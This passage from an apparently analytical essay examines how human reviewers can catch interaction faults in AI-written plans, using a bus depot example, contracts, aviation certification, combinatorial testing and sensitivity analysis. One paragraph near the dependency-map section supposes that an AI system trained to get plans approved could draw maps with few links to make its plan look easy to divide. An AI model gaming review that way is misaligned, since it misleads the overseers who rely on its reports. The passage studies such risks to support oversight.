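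The analysts also noticed that sections repeated one another and were inconsistent, which is unsurprising because the tool writes each section separately. Sinha Roy and colleagues see this separation as an advantage because the agents can concentrate on one section and produce more specific material. The tool was meant to validate the whole document, but that function wasn't working during the trial, so any consistency check was left to the human readers.

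A reviewer who read only one chapter could not tell whether it agreed with the others. The hazard and accident analyses in later chapters have to rely on the safety systems named in the overview and use the same figures. For example, in a comparison with two chatbots on one section, the tool gave the limit for leakage from the containment building as 10,500 cubic centimetres a second, but the source document gives 5,500. Suppose the accident chapter correctly used 5,500 to calculate how much radioactive material could escape, while staff tested the building against the overview's figure of 10,500. The building could pass its test and leak at almost twice the rate used in the calculation. Each number would look ordinary to someone who had only one of the chapters. A reader could find this error by checking the source document, but two chapters could also conflict because of design choices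 that are both reasonable.

The trial also could not establish the saving for a complete document. The 50 per cent is the analysts' estimate, and nobody timed them writing or correcting the chapter. Drafting time should grow roughly with the number of chapters, but the number of combinations to compare grows faster. If AI makes each chapter faster to write, checking chapters against one another will take a larger share of the work.

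The results also don't show how many faults the analysts missed, because nobody had planted any and there was no approved document in the same format for comparison. Some omissions also arose because the hypothetical reactor lacked design values that a real application would contain.

GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and was already old when the trial took place. On the single section used for comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received full marks on all four criteria, while the Microsoft tool averaged 2.5 out of 5. Newer models should therefore leave reviewers with far fewer obvious errors to find. Reviewers would then have more time to compare chapters, but they might also decide that a draft without obvious errors doesn't need that check.

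### What AI authorship changes for the reviewer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that working with agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Agents produce more material than a person can follow, and they ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. People who delegate the work also lose practice at it. The argument builds on what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: as a machine takes over more of a job, its operator becomes less prepared to step in when it fails.

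Losing practice seems particularly harmful to a reviewer's ability to notice interaction faults. The reviewer has to remember something from one part of a plan while reading another, and a person who worked on both parts is more likely to do so. A shorter charging window would probably worry someone who had drawn up the depot's winter energy budget, but not someone who had approved that budget in a minute as one of 50 items.

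But most reviewers of human plans didn't write those plans either. One of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed compared reading an agent's code to reading another person's handwriting, and a colleague's code presents the same difficulty. When several departments write a plan, perhaps nobody remembers all of it. An AI author is also easier to question. A reviewer can ask it to list everything that depends on the charging window, then ask again after each revision, while most engineers would lose patience with such repeated requests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent's explanation may not reflect what drove its actions, so the reviewer would still have to check the list against the plan.

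Two other differences between AI and human plans are harder to dismiss. The first is that fluent writing can make a plan seem more accurate than it is. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the smooth style of ChatGPT's answers as a sign that they were correct. A human plan is often visibly rough where two departments failed to agree, so a reviewer can see where to look, whereas an AI system can cover those places with the same confident prose it uses elsewhere. The second is that the errors themselves may be harder to notice, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes people catch, as Bowkis and colleagues point out.

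*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that relies partly on studies of other kinds of automation. None of the experiments above gave reviewers the same faults in AI-written and human-written versions of a plan. AI authorship plausibly makes interaction faults harder to find, but the size of the effect is unknown. An experiment with planted faults could measure it.

### Are AI-generated plans more tightly coupled?

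AI authorship could also make review harder by producing plans with more connections to check. An old argument for expecting this is that a process optimising only for results does not favour keeping a design's parts separate, because it does not penalise extra connections.

In 1996, Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure 100 cells of an electronic chip to distinguish two tones, selecting circuits only by how well they performed. The winning circuit worked, but nobody would have designed it that way. Some cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson fixed them in one state. An engineer who reviewed the wiring diagram would have concluded that those cells didn't matter.

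Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson showed in 2013 that a small change to the goal can prevent this. They evolved simple neural networks to recognise patterns on the left and right sides of an artificial retina. Networks selected for performance alone became entangled, but adding a penalty for each connection made them much more modular, often with separate parts for the two sides.

Language models, though, start from human work rather than random wiring. They learn from programs and documents that people wrote in modules, partly so that others could review them. Users can also ask for modular work, and designers can make it an explicit goal. *Repo0* (2026) describes a system that generates a whole program, measures how modular its design is, then splits or merges components to improve it. Thompson's argument may apply more strongly to models that developers have trained heavily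 to pass tests, because working code passes however its parts are connected.

The most direct measurements come from software, and they don't show a large increase in coupling. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, compared 74 Java projects, from six months before they adopted coding agents to six months after, with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of using them. They counted structural problems, mostly circular dependencies, where parts of a program depend on one another in a loop. They estimated that adopting agents increased the number of problems by 1.1 per cent, which could easily be chance, and the amount of code by 12.8 per cent.

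The number of problems per line of code declined, which could suggest that the agents improved the projects' structure, but Larsen and Moghaddam warn against this reading because the decline comes from the extra code. Six months may also be too short for structural problems to build up. They mention an earlier study by He and colleagues, in which code complexity rose by 41 per cent in 806 projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor. That figure measures how hard individual pieces of code are to follow, not how tightly they are coupled.

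*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written code with human code from the same projects. In Java, coupling between classes did not differ significantly. In Python, the human code was more coupled, but by too little to matter much in practice. The researchers identified AI code from comments in which programmers credited a tool such as ChatGPT, so their sample was code that people had chosen to keep and may have edited. Programmers mostly used AI for small, local changes, which offer few opportunities to add coupling between parts of a system.

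The Python result also depends on a questionable measure. *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics* (2026) criticises the usual count of coupling between classes for adding together two different things, the classes that a given class relies on and the classes that rely on it. The difference matters to a reviewer because people need to know the first when they read a class and the second when they change it.

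Copied code creates coupling that such counts miss. If a program contains the same pricing rule in two places, a developer who changes one must remember to change the other, though no dependency map links them. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) reports that pull requests from agents scored almost twice as high for redundancy as those from people. But Mao and colleagues, using a different measure, found that 14 per cent of lines were duplicated in AI code and 28 per cent in human code. The results could both be right, because the samples also differ. The first study used agents' pull requests, and the second used code that programmers had labelled as AI-written.

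Other researchers are more worried. Slater (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Technical Debt and Pattern Violation*, uses "hallucinated coupling" for a class that works correctly but relies on parts of the program that the intended design forbids it to use. A reviewer who tested the class alone would approve it. *Microskill Architecture* (2026) cites research in which more capable models wrote more sophisticated code with tighter coupling, and describes some generated code as "modular in name only". Its summary may be selective because it is also proposing its own remedy. Tools also differ, which makes it harder to give a general answer. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found bigger differences among five coding agents than between agents and people on several measures of quality and maintenance.

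None of these studies measures coupling in plans, and published measurements seem to be lacking. Results from code may not carry over to plans, because code has to name most of the other parts it uses. A tool can therefore count the connections, and a compiler rejects some of the broken ones. The components of the depot plan share a charging load that none of them mentions, and no compiler checks the plan.

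An organisation could collect some evidence from its own records. Each time somebody changes one component of a plan, it could count the approvals of other components that reviewers have to reopen, then compare AI-written plans with human-written ones for similar jobs. This would undercount links that everybody overlooked.

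## Can a plan be divided so that component review works?

A good division keeps most interactions inside one component, where a single reviewer can see them. Written contracts can then cover the interactions that remain. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* gives similar advice to engineers who build systems from several AI models and tools. It warns that such systems accumulate hidden dependencies and recommends loosely coupled modules with explicit interface contracts. For a written plan, the procedure has six steps:

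1. List what each component assumes about the others.
2. Record these dependencies in a map.
3. Put components that depend on one another into one group.
4. Write a contract for each group, stating what it assumes about the other groups and what it guarantees to them.
5. Review each group against its contract.
6. Check that some other group guarantees every assumption.

The last step covers the whole plan, but it takes far less reading than a full review because reviewers check only the contracts. At the bus depot, reviewers would have found in this step that nobody had guaranteed the 6.5-hour charging window.

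### Finding the groups

A design structure matrix is a square table that maps dependencies, with the same components down the side and across the top. The engineer Donald Steward published the method in 1981. The matrix below shows the bus depot plan with a driver rota added. An X means that the component in that row depends on information from the component in that column.

| | Buses | Timetable | Connection | Chargers | Driver rota |
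|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Buses** | – | X | | | |
| **Timetable** | X | – | X | | |
| **Connection** | X | X | – | | |
| **Chargers** | X | X | X | – | |
| **Driver rota** | | X | | | – |

The buses need batteries large enough for the daily distance in the timetable. The timetable has to leave the buses in the depot long enough to charge, and charging time depends on how much energy they use and how much power the connection supplies. The connection has to deliver that energy in the hours the timetable allows for charging.

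If every X were below the diagonal, reviewers could work from top to bottom, and each would rely only on decisions that someone had already approved. Putting the components in a different order sometimes achieves this. It can't here, because the buses, timetable and connection form a cycle, and whichever comes first needs information from one that comes later. The city can treat the three as one review unit:

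| | Energy supply | Chargers | Driver rota |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Energy supply** (buses, timetable, connection) | – | | |
| **Chargers** | X | – | |
| **Driver rota** | X | | – |

All the marks are now below the diagonal. The new unit also contains the three components that together cause the overload, so its reviewer has every number needed to find it.

A program can find these units quickly, even in a plan with thousands of components, by grouping any two that depend on each other directly or through a chain of others. In *Eureka*, Wong, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system for long research tasks that handles cycles this way. They prove that a task is complete if every smallest subtask is correct and a further check passes each time the system combines results. That check has to cover consistency between the parts, their interfaces and their shared assumptions. A cycle also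 needs a joint check, because claims supported only by one another can all be wrong, as when the battery specification and the timetable each cite the other.

The proof assumes a reliable combining check, which component review lacks. Eureka completed all 170 of its long test tasks without accepting any result that its own checks hadn't certified, but this is little evidence that those checks would work on a transport plan. Its more directly useful result is that following the dependency map avoided 65 per cent of the repeated computation in 12,000 tests in which something changed partway through. Reviewers might similarly use a good map to identify which approvals they don't need to reopen.

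Grouping stops helping when a shared budget or deadline puts the whole plan into one group. Even a plan that can be divided isn't always worth dividing. Wong and colleagues note that the total effort must include switching between the parts, coordinating them and combining the results. If one person can review a plan in eight hours, splitting it into four reviews of an hour and a half saves no time when coordination and the final check take another two hours, though the split may still be worthwhile if it makes the result more reliable.

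### Contracts and circular promises

A contract lets the city break a cycle instead of merging its components. Computer scientists call the method assume-guarantee reasoning, and its basic rule has two premises and a conclusion:

- Component 1 guarantees G, provided that A is true.
- Component 2 guarantees A, without relying on component 1.
- Therefore, components 1 and 2 together guarantee G.

At the depot, G could be "the charging load stays within 5 MW." The connection's engineer guarantees this if the buses need at most 28.5 MWh a night and have at least 5.7 hours to charge. The fleet manager guarantees the energy limit, and the timetable office guarantees the hours. The load is then at most 28.5 / 5.7, or 5 MW, and neither the fleet manager nor the timetable office needs to see the other's work.

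The rule fails if component 2 guarantees A only when G is true. Suppose two city departments each promise to pay half the cost of the depot once the other has paid. If neither pays, both have still kept their promises, because "if A then G" and "if G then A" are both true when A and G are both false.

Circular guarantees can still be sound if each one relies only on what the other side has already done and something starts the sequence. Suppose the charging window is 6.5 hours, so a bus can take on 325 kWh a night. The charging team promises that a bus returning with at least 25 kWh will leave full, at 350 kWh. The drivers promise that a bus leaving full will return with at least 25 kWh. If every bus is full on the first morning, it returns with enough that evening, leaves full the next morning, and so on.

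Without that first full charge, both teams could keep their promises and the bus might still never be full. A bus delivered empty would leave with 325 kWh, use all of it on a cold day and return empty, and this could repeat throughout a long cold spell. The decisions in a written plan often have no such order in time. If the battery size and the timetable depend on each other and the city must settle both before construction, somebody has to check them together or set one of them first.

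### How aviation made separate approval work

Regulators have accepted a limited form of component approval for aircraft software. On older airliners, each function, such as the autopilot, had its own computer. Integrated modular avionics runs several functions on shared computers, which reduces duplicate equipment but gives the programs new ways to interfere with one another. In *Modular Certification*, Rushby (2001) asked whether regulators could approve such programs separately. At the time, they certified an aircraft only as a whole.

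John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, first explained that this can't work for components in general because hazards can cross the boundaries engineers draw for normal operation. Concorde's tyres, for example, had known interfaces with the rest of the aircraft. They carried its weight on the runway and gave off heat after the wheels folded away. A reviewer could have checked the tyres against every requirement that followed from these interfaces. But a disintegrating tyre could also pierce the fuel tanks in the wing, and no list of normal interfaces included that. On a different aircraft, the same tyre might have been harmless.

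He thought separate approval might be feasible for programs that share a computer, on three conditions:

- **Partitioning.** The shared system must prevent a faulty program from changing another program's data or stopping it from running. The programs can't be responsible for this themselves, since a faulty one may ignore its obligations.
- **Contracts for failures as well as normal operation.** A thrust reverser, which helps an aircraft slow down after landing, may use data from the engine controller. Its contract has to cover what it will do if the data stop or become corrupt.
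- **Controlled failure.** A fault in one program must not cause a worse one elsewhere. Engineers rank faults and guarantees by severity, with normal operation at level 0. A program whose own faults are no worse than level 2, and whose neighbours all deliver level 2 or better, must itself deliver level 2 or better.

He also advised engineers not to let one program control another's progress. A program that waits for the recipient of its data to send an acknowledgement could wait forever if the recipient has failed. The acknowledgement, though intended to improve reliability, would have tightened the coupling between the two programs.

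European regulators now use something similar to what Rushby proposed. *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018) explains how the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives developers credit for modules and programs that they have verified separately. The developer of a shared computer lists every condition that programs running on it must meet, and the developer of each program shows that it meets them. Somebody then has to verify that the full set of programs meets the conditions together, and the depot plan had no equivalent of this check.

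With these checks, engineers don't have to retest every program on the complete system, but they must show that the programs are as well isolated as they would be on separate computers. Even so, EASA's approval applies to a type of aircraft, a change to one, or a piece of equipment under a separate authorisation, not to a piece of software wherever it might be used.

New technology can also undermine the conditions for component review. *Incremental Assurance of Multicore Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* (Matthews and VanderLeest, 2021) notes that the main industry standard predates the use of multicore processors in aircraft. Programs on different cores often share memory and can slow one another down, a dependency that an older map would not have needed to include.

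Plans outside computing rarely have anything as strong as partitioning. A city can keep separate bank accounts for two parts of a project, but it can't stop late foundations from delaying the roof. The depot's charging software is a partial exception, because it can cap the load at 5 MW however much power the buses need. The cap protects the connection but leaves the buses short of charge, so they may break down or return late the next day and have even less time to charge. A contract for abnormal nights would have to specify which buses charge first and which routes the city cancels.

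### What contracts cost the bus depot

The limits of 28.5 MWh and 5.7 hours make the depot safe to approve in parts, but they also rule out plans that would work:

| Case | Energy per night | Charging window | Load | Works with 5 MW? | Meets both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use, normal window | 25 MWh | 6.5 hours | 3.85 MW | Yes | Yes |
| Winter use only | 32.5 MWh | 6.5 hours | 5 MW | Yes | No |
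| Shorter window only | 25 MWh | 5 hours | 5 MW | Yes | No |
| Both | 32.5 MWh | 5 hours | 6.5 MW | No | No |

A city that kept the old timetable all year could run its buses through the winter on the 5 MW connection. The contracts rule this out because using 32.5 MWh would exceed their energy limit. The city would have to buy buses with more efficient heating or shorten the routes, although neither change is necessary.

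Different limits would still rule out some workable combinations. A guaranteed window of 6.5 hours would allow 32.5 MWh but forbid the later evening buses even in July. Of all the combinations of 25 to 32.5 MWh and 5 to 6.5 hours, half keep the load within 5 MW. The limits of 28.5 MWh and 5.7 hours permit just under half of those, and no pair of fixed limits could permit more than half.

The loss grows with the number of components that share a resource. Suppose n components share a fixed budget, and each gets a spending limit in advance, with the limits adding up to the budget. The best choice of limits permits a fraction n!/nⁿ of the spending combinations that fit the budget, which is 50 per cent for two components, 22 per cent for three, 9 per cent for four and 0.04 per cent for ten. This calculation treats every combination as equally likely, which exaggerates the loss when planners already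 know roughly what each component will cost. But it explains why some departments with fixed budgets can run short while others have money left over.

More detailed contracts waste less. The city could set limits of 32.5 MWh and 6.5 hours in winter, and 25 MWh and 5 hours for the rest of the year. Both workable cases then pass in the right season, and late buses can run outside winter. But reviewers have to check four limits instead of two, and somebody has to decide which limits apply on a freezing night in October. The city could also avoid the limits by paying for a 7 MW connection.

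### AI systems that plan in parts

Some AI systems already write contracts for the parts of their own plans. AuditCoder (Huang, Zhou and Lyu, 2026), which writes programs, gives each part of its plan an identifier, a goal and a contract before it writes any code, then records which code implements which part. If the finished program fails a test, AuditCoder looks for the part responsible and rewrites only that part or its branch of the plan.

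The first version of the program failed on 52 of 200 programming problems. AuditCoder selected something to repair in 44 of those cases, and 30 of the repaired programs passed hidden tests. It limited each repair to selected sections, which averaged 22 per cent of the plan's parts. After every repair, it reran all its development tests, because a change to one part can affect others whose code stays the same.

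Its final success rate on these problems was 89 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for a leading system that keeps no such records. On a second set of tasks it did slightly worse than that system, so keeping the records doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. Huang and colleagues didn't measure whether the records help human reviewers.

They also compared two problems that differ in how well they divide. One had natural stages, such as reading the input, building a table and adding up the results, and AuditCoder succeeded in all ten attempts. The other involved character counts, matching pairs, rewards and a flow that had to balance, which together determined which answers were allowed. AuditCoder succeeded in only one of ten attempts, because solving any part separately discarded information that the other parts needed. The researchers suggest treating such interdependent constraints as a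 single unit, redrawing the plan, or declining to repair it in parts. They chose the two problems as illustrations, so the results don't show how common either kind is.

Mathematical proofs provide a cleaner test of dividing work, because the Lean proof assistant checks that the pieces fit together. The main risk is wasting effort on lemmas for a plan that can't succeed. *MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviews the plan for dividing a difficult goal into lemmas before assigning them. An AI judge checks whether the plan relies on anything false or unavailable and whether the division makes the problem easier. It rejects a plan that has several easy lemmas and one as hard as the original goal.

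This review made little difference by itself. On a set of 100 advanced algebra problems, Claude Fable 5 proved 77 as an ordinary coding agent and 76 with a system that divided goals and judged each plan. GPT-5.6 Sol proved 70 and 72, respectively. Maestro proved 91 with Claude Fable 5 and 84 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Maestro also has a coordinator that reads every report of a failed attempt and can change any part of the plan, including parts it has already approved.

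One of the problems asks for a counterexample to Hilbert's fourteenth problem, and most of the lemmas in the standard construction depend on an early choice of curve. Maestro started with a curve that didn't work. After two lemmas failed, the coordinator traced the failures to the curve, replaced it and discarded 22 lemmas, 19 of which the system had already proved. It kept six, added 11 and finished the proof 1.4 hours later. The simpler system had also made a bad early choice, but it couldn't revise it and eventually stopped without finishing the proof.

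The 19 discarded proofs were all correct, so an organisation that measures progress by counting approved components would have recorded a setback when the project was finally on the right track. Maestro could also abandon its work with little loss, but a city that has already ordered 100 buses can't.

### Combining the reliability of components

People and AI systems sometimes fail to keep even good contracts. A common way to estimate the reliability of the whole plan is to multiply the reliabilities of its components, which assumes that they fail independently. By this estimate, four components that each meet their contracts 95 per cent of the time would all do so about 81 per cent of the time.

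*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested that assumption on 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same small Mistral model, both failed in 90 per cent of the cases where at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the overlap, but choosing that model from another company made no significant further difference.

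Whether this overlap is dangerous depends on how the components work together. If a plan needs every component to succeed, failures that coincide spoil fewer attempts than failures on separate occasions, so multiplying the components' success rates tends to underestimate the plan's reliability. If one component is there to catch another's mistakes, multiplying their failure rates is too optimistic. Suppose a writer and a reviewer each fail on 10 per cent of tasks. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 per cent of tasks. With the 90 per cent overlap, both would fail on about 9.5 per cent.

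Bhardwaj and colleagues also calculate a minimum rate at which all components succeed, without assuming that they fail independently. This minimum is often too low to be useful when it is calculated only from each component's reliability. For four components that each succeed 75 per cent of the time, it is zero, because each could fail on a different quarter of the tasks. Measuring how often components succeed together raises the minimum. For one four-stage process, it was 25 per cent when calculated from the success rates of single stages and pairs, and 41 per cent when the rates for groups of three were added.

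These calculations count a system as successful if every component meets its contract, so the original depot would have counted as a success. To rule out such cases, Bhardwaj and colleagues list conditions for connecting two agents. The first agent's output must be in a form the second accepts, and the first agent's guarantees must imply everything the second assumes. The first must not be allowed to do anything the second's rules prohibit. If the first recovers from an error, its output must still satisfy the second's assumptions.

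The method also needs many runs of similar tasks, so it doesn't suit a city that builds a depot only once. It would suit an organisation that approves hundreds of plans from the same AI system and records how often different components turn out to be wrong in the same plan.

### Who checks the map?

A program can do the last step of the procedure, matching assumptions to guarantees. *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) presents a language called LARA, in which researchers declare their claims, evidence, assumptions and known objections. A checker then labels each claim justified, defeated, contested or "gap", meaning that its support is incomplete. If the connection's engineer assumed a 5.7-hour window and nobody guaranteed it, a similar checker could flag the gap immediately, and again after every revision.

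However, the checker covers only what somebody has declared. It can't verify that a formal statement matches the sentence it is supposed to represent, or that a measurement is accurate. Similarly, AuditCoder's automatic checks can confirm that every dependency listed in a plan points to a part that exists, but not that the list is correct or complete.

Rushby's *Compositional Assurance* distinguishes interfaces that engineers have overlooked from those they never intended. Two control programs may exchange no data but still affect each other because both act on the same engine. Components can also interact through a shared resource or because something has failed. His related slides, *Compositional Certification*, state the requirement as "no unintended interactions". At the depot, a fire at one charger could close half the yard, and a cold night that raises the buses' energy use could also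 make drivers late. Neither link would appear on a map that records only which documents use figures from which others.

An AI system that wrote the plan can draw the map in seconds, but the map may have the same gaps as a coding agent's diagram of its own code. If developers have trained the system to get plans approved, it may also benefit from a map with few links, because that makes the plan look easy to divide. A map with hundreds of trivial links would also be a mistake, because it would put everything into one group and give reviewers no help.

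A better check is to have somebody else draw a second map from the components without seeing the first. Comparing the two also gives a rough estimate of how many links both missed. Suppose the first map has 30 links, the second has 24, and 18 appear in both. The second map then includes 60 per cent of the first map's links. If it also includes 60 per cent of all links, there are about 40 in total. The two maps together contain 36 different links, so both missed about four.

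This estimate is reliable only if the mapmakers work independently and every link is equally easy to find. Two copies of one model are likely to overlook the same links, so their maps would agree closely and the estimate of missing links would be too low. A person who has run a depot, or at least a different model with access to different records, would be a better comparison.

Reviewers can also test a map by changing one assumption and asking the AI system to revise the plan. If the system shortens the charging window and then changes the batteries, the map should contain a chain of links from the timetable to the buses. A simpler check is to ask each specialist what change elsewhere in the plan would make them withdraw their approval. The electrical engineer would probably mention the charging window, even if nobody had shown them the timetable.

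## How can a coupled plan be tested as a whole?

A test of the whole plan can expose a dependency that everyone left off the dependency map, because the components interact during the test whether or not anyone has listed how. For example, a city could simulate its bus depot through a cold week and discover that the timetable affects the grid connection. But the city has to choose conditions that trigger the fault, and 20 uncertain conditions with two settings each give more than a million combinations.

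### How many conditions does a failure need?

The best data on this come from software. In the late 1990s, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began counting how many conditions had to occur together to trigger each recorded failure. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* gives the example of a medical device that failed only when two conditions occurred together, an altitude setting of 0 metres and a flow below 2.2 litres a minute.

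*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a large scientific database that NASA was developing. One condition was enough to trigger 67 per cent of the failures, up to two triggered 93 per cent, and up to three triggered 98 per cent. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (2009) reports corresponding figures of about 40, 70 and 90 per cent for a web server. No failure in these studies needed more than six conditions. The counts depend on how well people described the failures, and only 109 of 342 medical device recalls had enough detail to include.

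The depot's overload needs two conditions, winter energy use and the shorter charging window, but it involves three components because the connection's capacity also matters. Checking the components in pairs missed the overload. Tests of the whole depot that cover every pair of conditions can reveal it, because they must include a winter night with the shorter window, and the connection is part of every test.

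### Covering every combination of a few factors

A covering array is a list of tests in which every combination of settings for any t factors appears at least once. The tester chooses t. The array below covers every pair (t = 2) for three factors at the depot. The number of broken chargers doesn't change the load, provided staff move buses between the working chargers.

| Test | Energy use | Charging window | Broken chargers | Load | Within 5 MW? |
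|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 6.5 hours | None | 3.85 MW | Yes |
| 2 | Normal | 5 hours | Five | 5.0 MW | Yes, just |
| 3 | Winter | 6.5 hours | Five | 5.0 MW | Yes, just |
| 4 | Winter | 5 hours | None | 6.5 MW | No |

Four tests cover all the pairs, while covering every combination takes eight. The four would miss a fault that occurs only when winter use, the short window and broken chargers happen together.

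The saving grows quickly with the number of factors, because each test covers many combinations. A single test of 20 factors covers 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, which a reviewer comparing components would have to examine separately. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, show an array of 13 tests that covers every group of three among ten two-way factors, which have 1,024 combinations in total. For n factors with v settings each, the number of tests grows roughly as vᵗ log n. Extra factors are therefore cheap, but a higher t is expensive:

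| Factors, each with five settings | Size of group covered | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 444 |
| 20 | 4 | 3,019 |
| 30 | 4 | 3,749 |

*Combinatorial Software Testing* reports a comparison of two teams on each of ten commercial projects. One team chose tests in its usual way, and the other used a tool that covered all pairs of parameter values. The teams with the tool found 2.4 times as many defects per hour and 13 per cent more in total, though the person who ran the comparison sells such a tool.

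Testing every pair of factors isn't always enough. Kuhn and colleagues tested 41 faulty versions of a module from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Tests of all pairs found 53 per cent of the faults, while tests of all combinations of up to five factors found every fault.

### Why plans may need different tests

Software failures may need few conditions because of how people write programs. A typical fault sits inside a branch that runs only if one condition holds, and that branch may be nested inside another. A plan's budget, by contrast, adds up every component's cost, so 20 small overruns can together cause a failure that no group of three would show. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the tendency for software failures to involve few factors the "interaction rule" and says that covering four to six factors doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

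Many of a plan's quantities also vary continuously, so someone has to choose which values to test. Suppose the depot's tester uses 300 kWh per bus for winter and 6 hours for a short night. Together these give a load of 100 × 300 / 6, or exactly 5 MW, and the array passes. The actual winter need of 325 kWh and the 5-hour window would together still overload the connection. Testing the extremes of each range would catch this overload, but it would miss a failure that occurs only at intermediate values.

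The order of events can matter too. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warn that their approach may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and a plan is largely such a sequence. The depot's buses run short of charge only on the second cold day, so the plan would pass a one-day test that starts with full batteries, even under the worst conditions.

The closest evidence about planning comes from Remote Agent, software that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo describe an earlier study in which tests of all pairs of inputs found over 80 per cent of the planner's faults in correctness or in reaching a workable plan, but only about half of the faults in its engine and interfaces. These faults were in the software, not in a plan that somebody had to approve.

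The tester also needs to know the right result for each test. Kuhn and colleagues had to write a formal specification of the collision-avoidance module before a program could generate 17,000 tests with their expected results. Running the tests then took only minutes. At the depot, a tester could check results against "every bus leaves with enough charge for its route", but not against "the service is good".

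### Measuring how much factors matter together

Variance-based sensitivity analysis estimates how much of the uncertainty in a result comes from each factor alone and how much from combinations. It needs a model that calculates the result Y for any settings, and a probability for each setting. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) gives the central role to two measures, both named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol':

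- The first-order index of factor X is Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y). It is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the value of X.
- The total index of X is E[Var(Y | every factor except X)] / Var(Y). It is the share that would remain, on average, if someone knew everything except X.

For the depot, let Y be 1 if the connection overloads and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose winter use and the short window are independent and each have a probability of 1/2. An overload requires both, so its probability is 1/4 and the variance of Y is 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16. The chance of an overload is 1/2 in winter and zero otherwise, and these two values have a variance of 1/16. The first-order index for winter use is 1/16 divided by 3/16, or 1/3. The index for the window is also 1/3, and the remaining third of the variance comes from the two factors acting together. Each factor's total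 index is 2/3, its own third plus the shared third.

If an overload needs k such conditions at once, each has a first-order index of 1/(2ᵏ − 1). Together, single factors explain k/(2ᵏ − 1) of the variance:

| Conditions needed | First-order index of each | All single factors together | Total index of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 14% | 43% | 57% |
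| 5 | 3% | 16% | 52% |

An analyst who looked only at first-order indices might dismiss all five factors in the last row, although failure requires every one of them. The large gap between the two indices is the warning sign, and it widens as the conditions become rarer. If cold nights and short windows each occur one night in ten, their interaction accounts for 82 per cent of the variance.

The choice of Y can hide the interaction between the two factors. If Y is the load in megawatts, the factors acting separately explain over 99 per cent of its variance, because the load rises fairly steadily with each. The interaction becomes important only when Y is whether the load exceeds 5 MW. An analysis of a plan should therefore test whether the plan meets its limits, as well as measuring the quantities being limited.

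Total indices can add up to more than 1 because they count each interaction once for every factor in it, as *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) explains. The depot's add up to 4/3. The usual method also requires the factors to be independent, and they aren't if snow both delays the buses and raises their energy use. In *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) describe Shapley values as an alternative that allows for dependence. Shapley values share each interaction equally among its factors, which would give each of the depot's two independent factors one half.

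The calculations can take many runs. A common design needs N(p + 2) runs for p factors, so 20 factors with N = 1,000 require 22,000. If each run is slow, an analyst can fit an emulator, a fast statistical approximation, to fewer runs. For a ten-input model of material strength, Francom and Nachtsheim's emulator used 1,000 runs, and its indices matched those that another method produced from two million.

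Many analysts change only one factor at a time. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that 42 per cent failed to explore combinations of factors properly, usually for this reason. With ten factors, changing one at a time leaves more than 99.75 per cent of the space of combinations unexplored. Even a thorough analysis covers only the factors included in the model.

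### Starting from the accident

Hazard analysis can suggest factors that nobody has yet included. Nancy Leveson, one of the engineers who argued that accidents can happen without any component failing, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) at MIT. It treats a system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, that give instructions and receive feedback. The analysis has four steps:

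1. Name the losses to avoid and the states of the whole system that could lead to them. At the depot, a bus in service without enough charge could strand its passengers.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback they get. The charging software sets the power, the timetable office sets departure times, and a dispatcher sends out the buses.
3. For each instruction, ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
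4. Work out how each dangerous instruction could come about.

At the depot, the command "stop charging" is dangerous if it comes before the battery holds enough energy for the day. When the analysts ask how that could happen, they are led to the departure time, then the energy a bus needs on a cold day, then the power available. Because they start from the hazard, they can reach all three components without a map that already links them. They may also notice that the dispatcher has no display of each bus's charge.

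The questions also fit past accidents. Mars Polar Lander probably shut down its engines too early, and MCAS lowered the nose of the 737 MAX when it shouldn't have. But JPL's experts had also considered an early shutdown, and a wrong description of the software misled them. STPA depends just as much on accurate information about the parts. It also doesn't give probabilities or calculate whether 5 MW is enough, so its scenarios are best used as a list of things to simulate or test.

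### Simulations and staged trials

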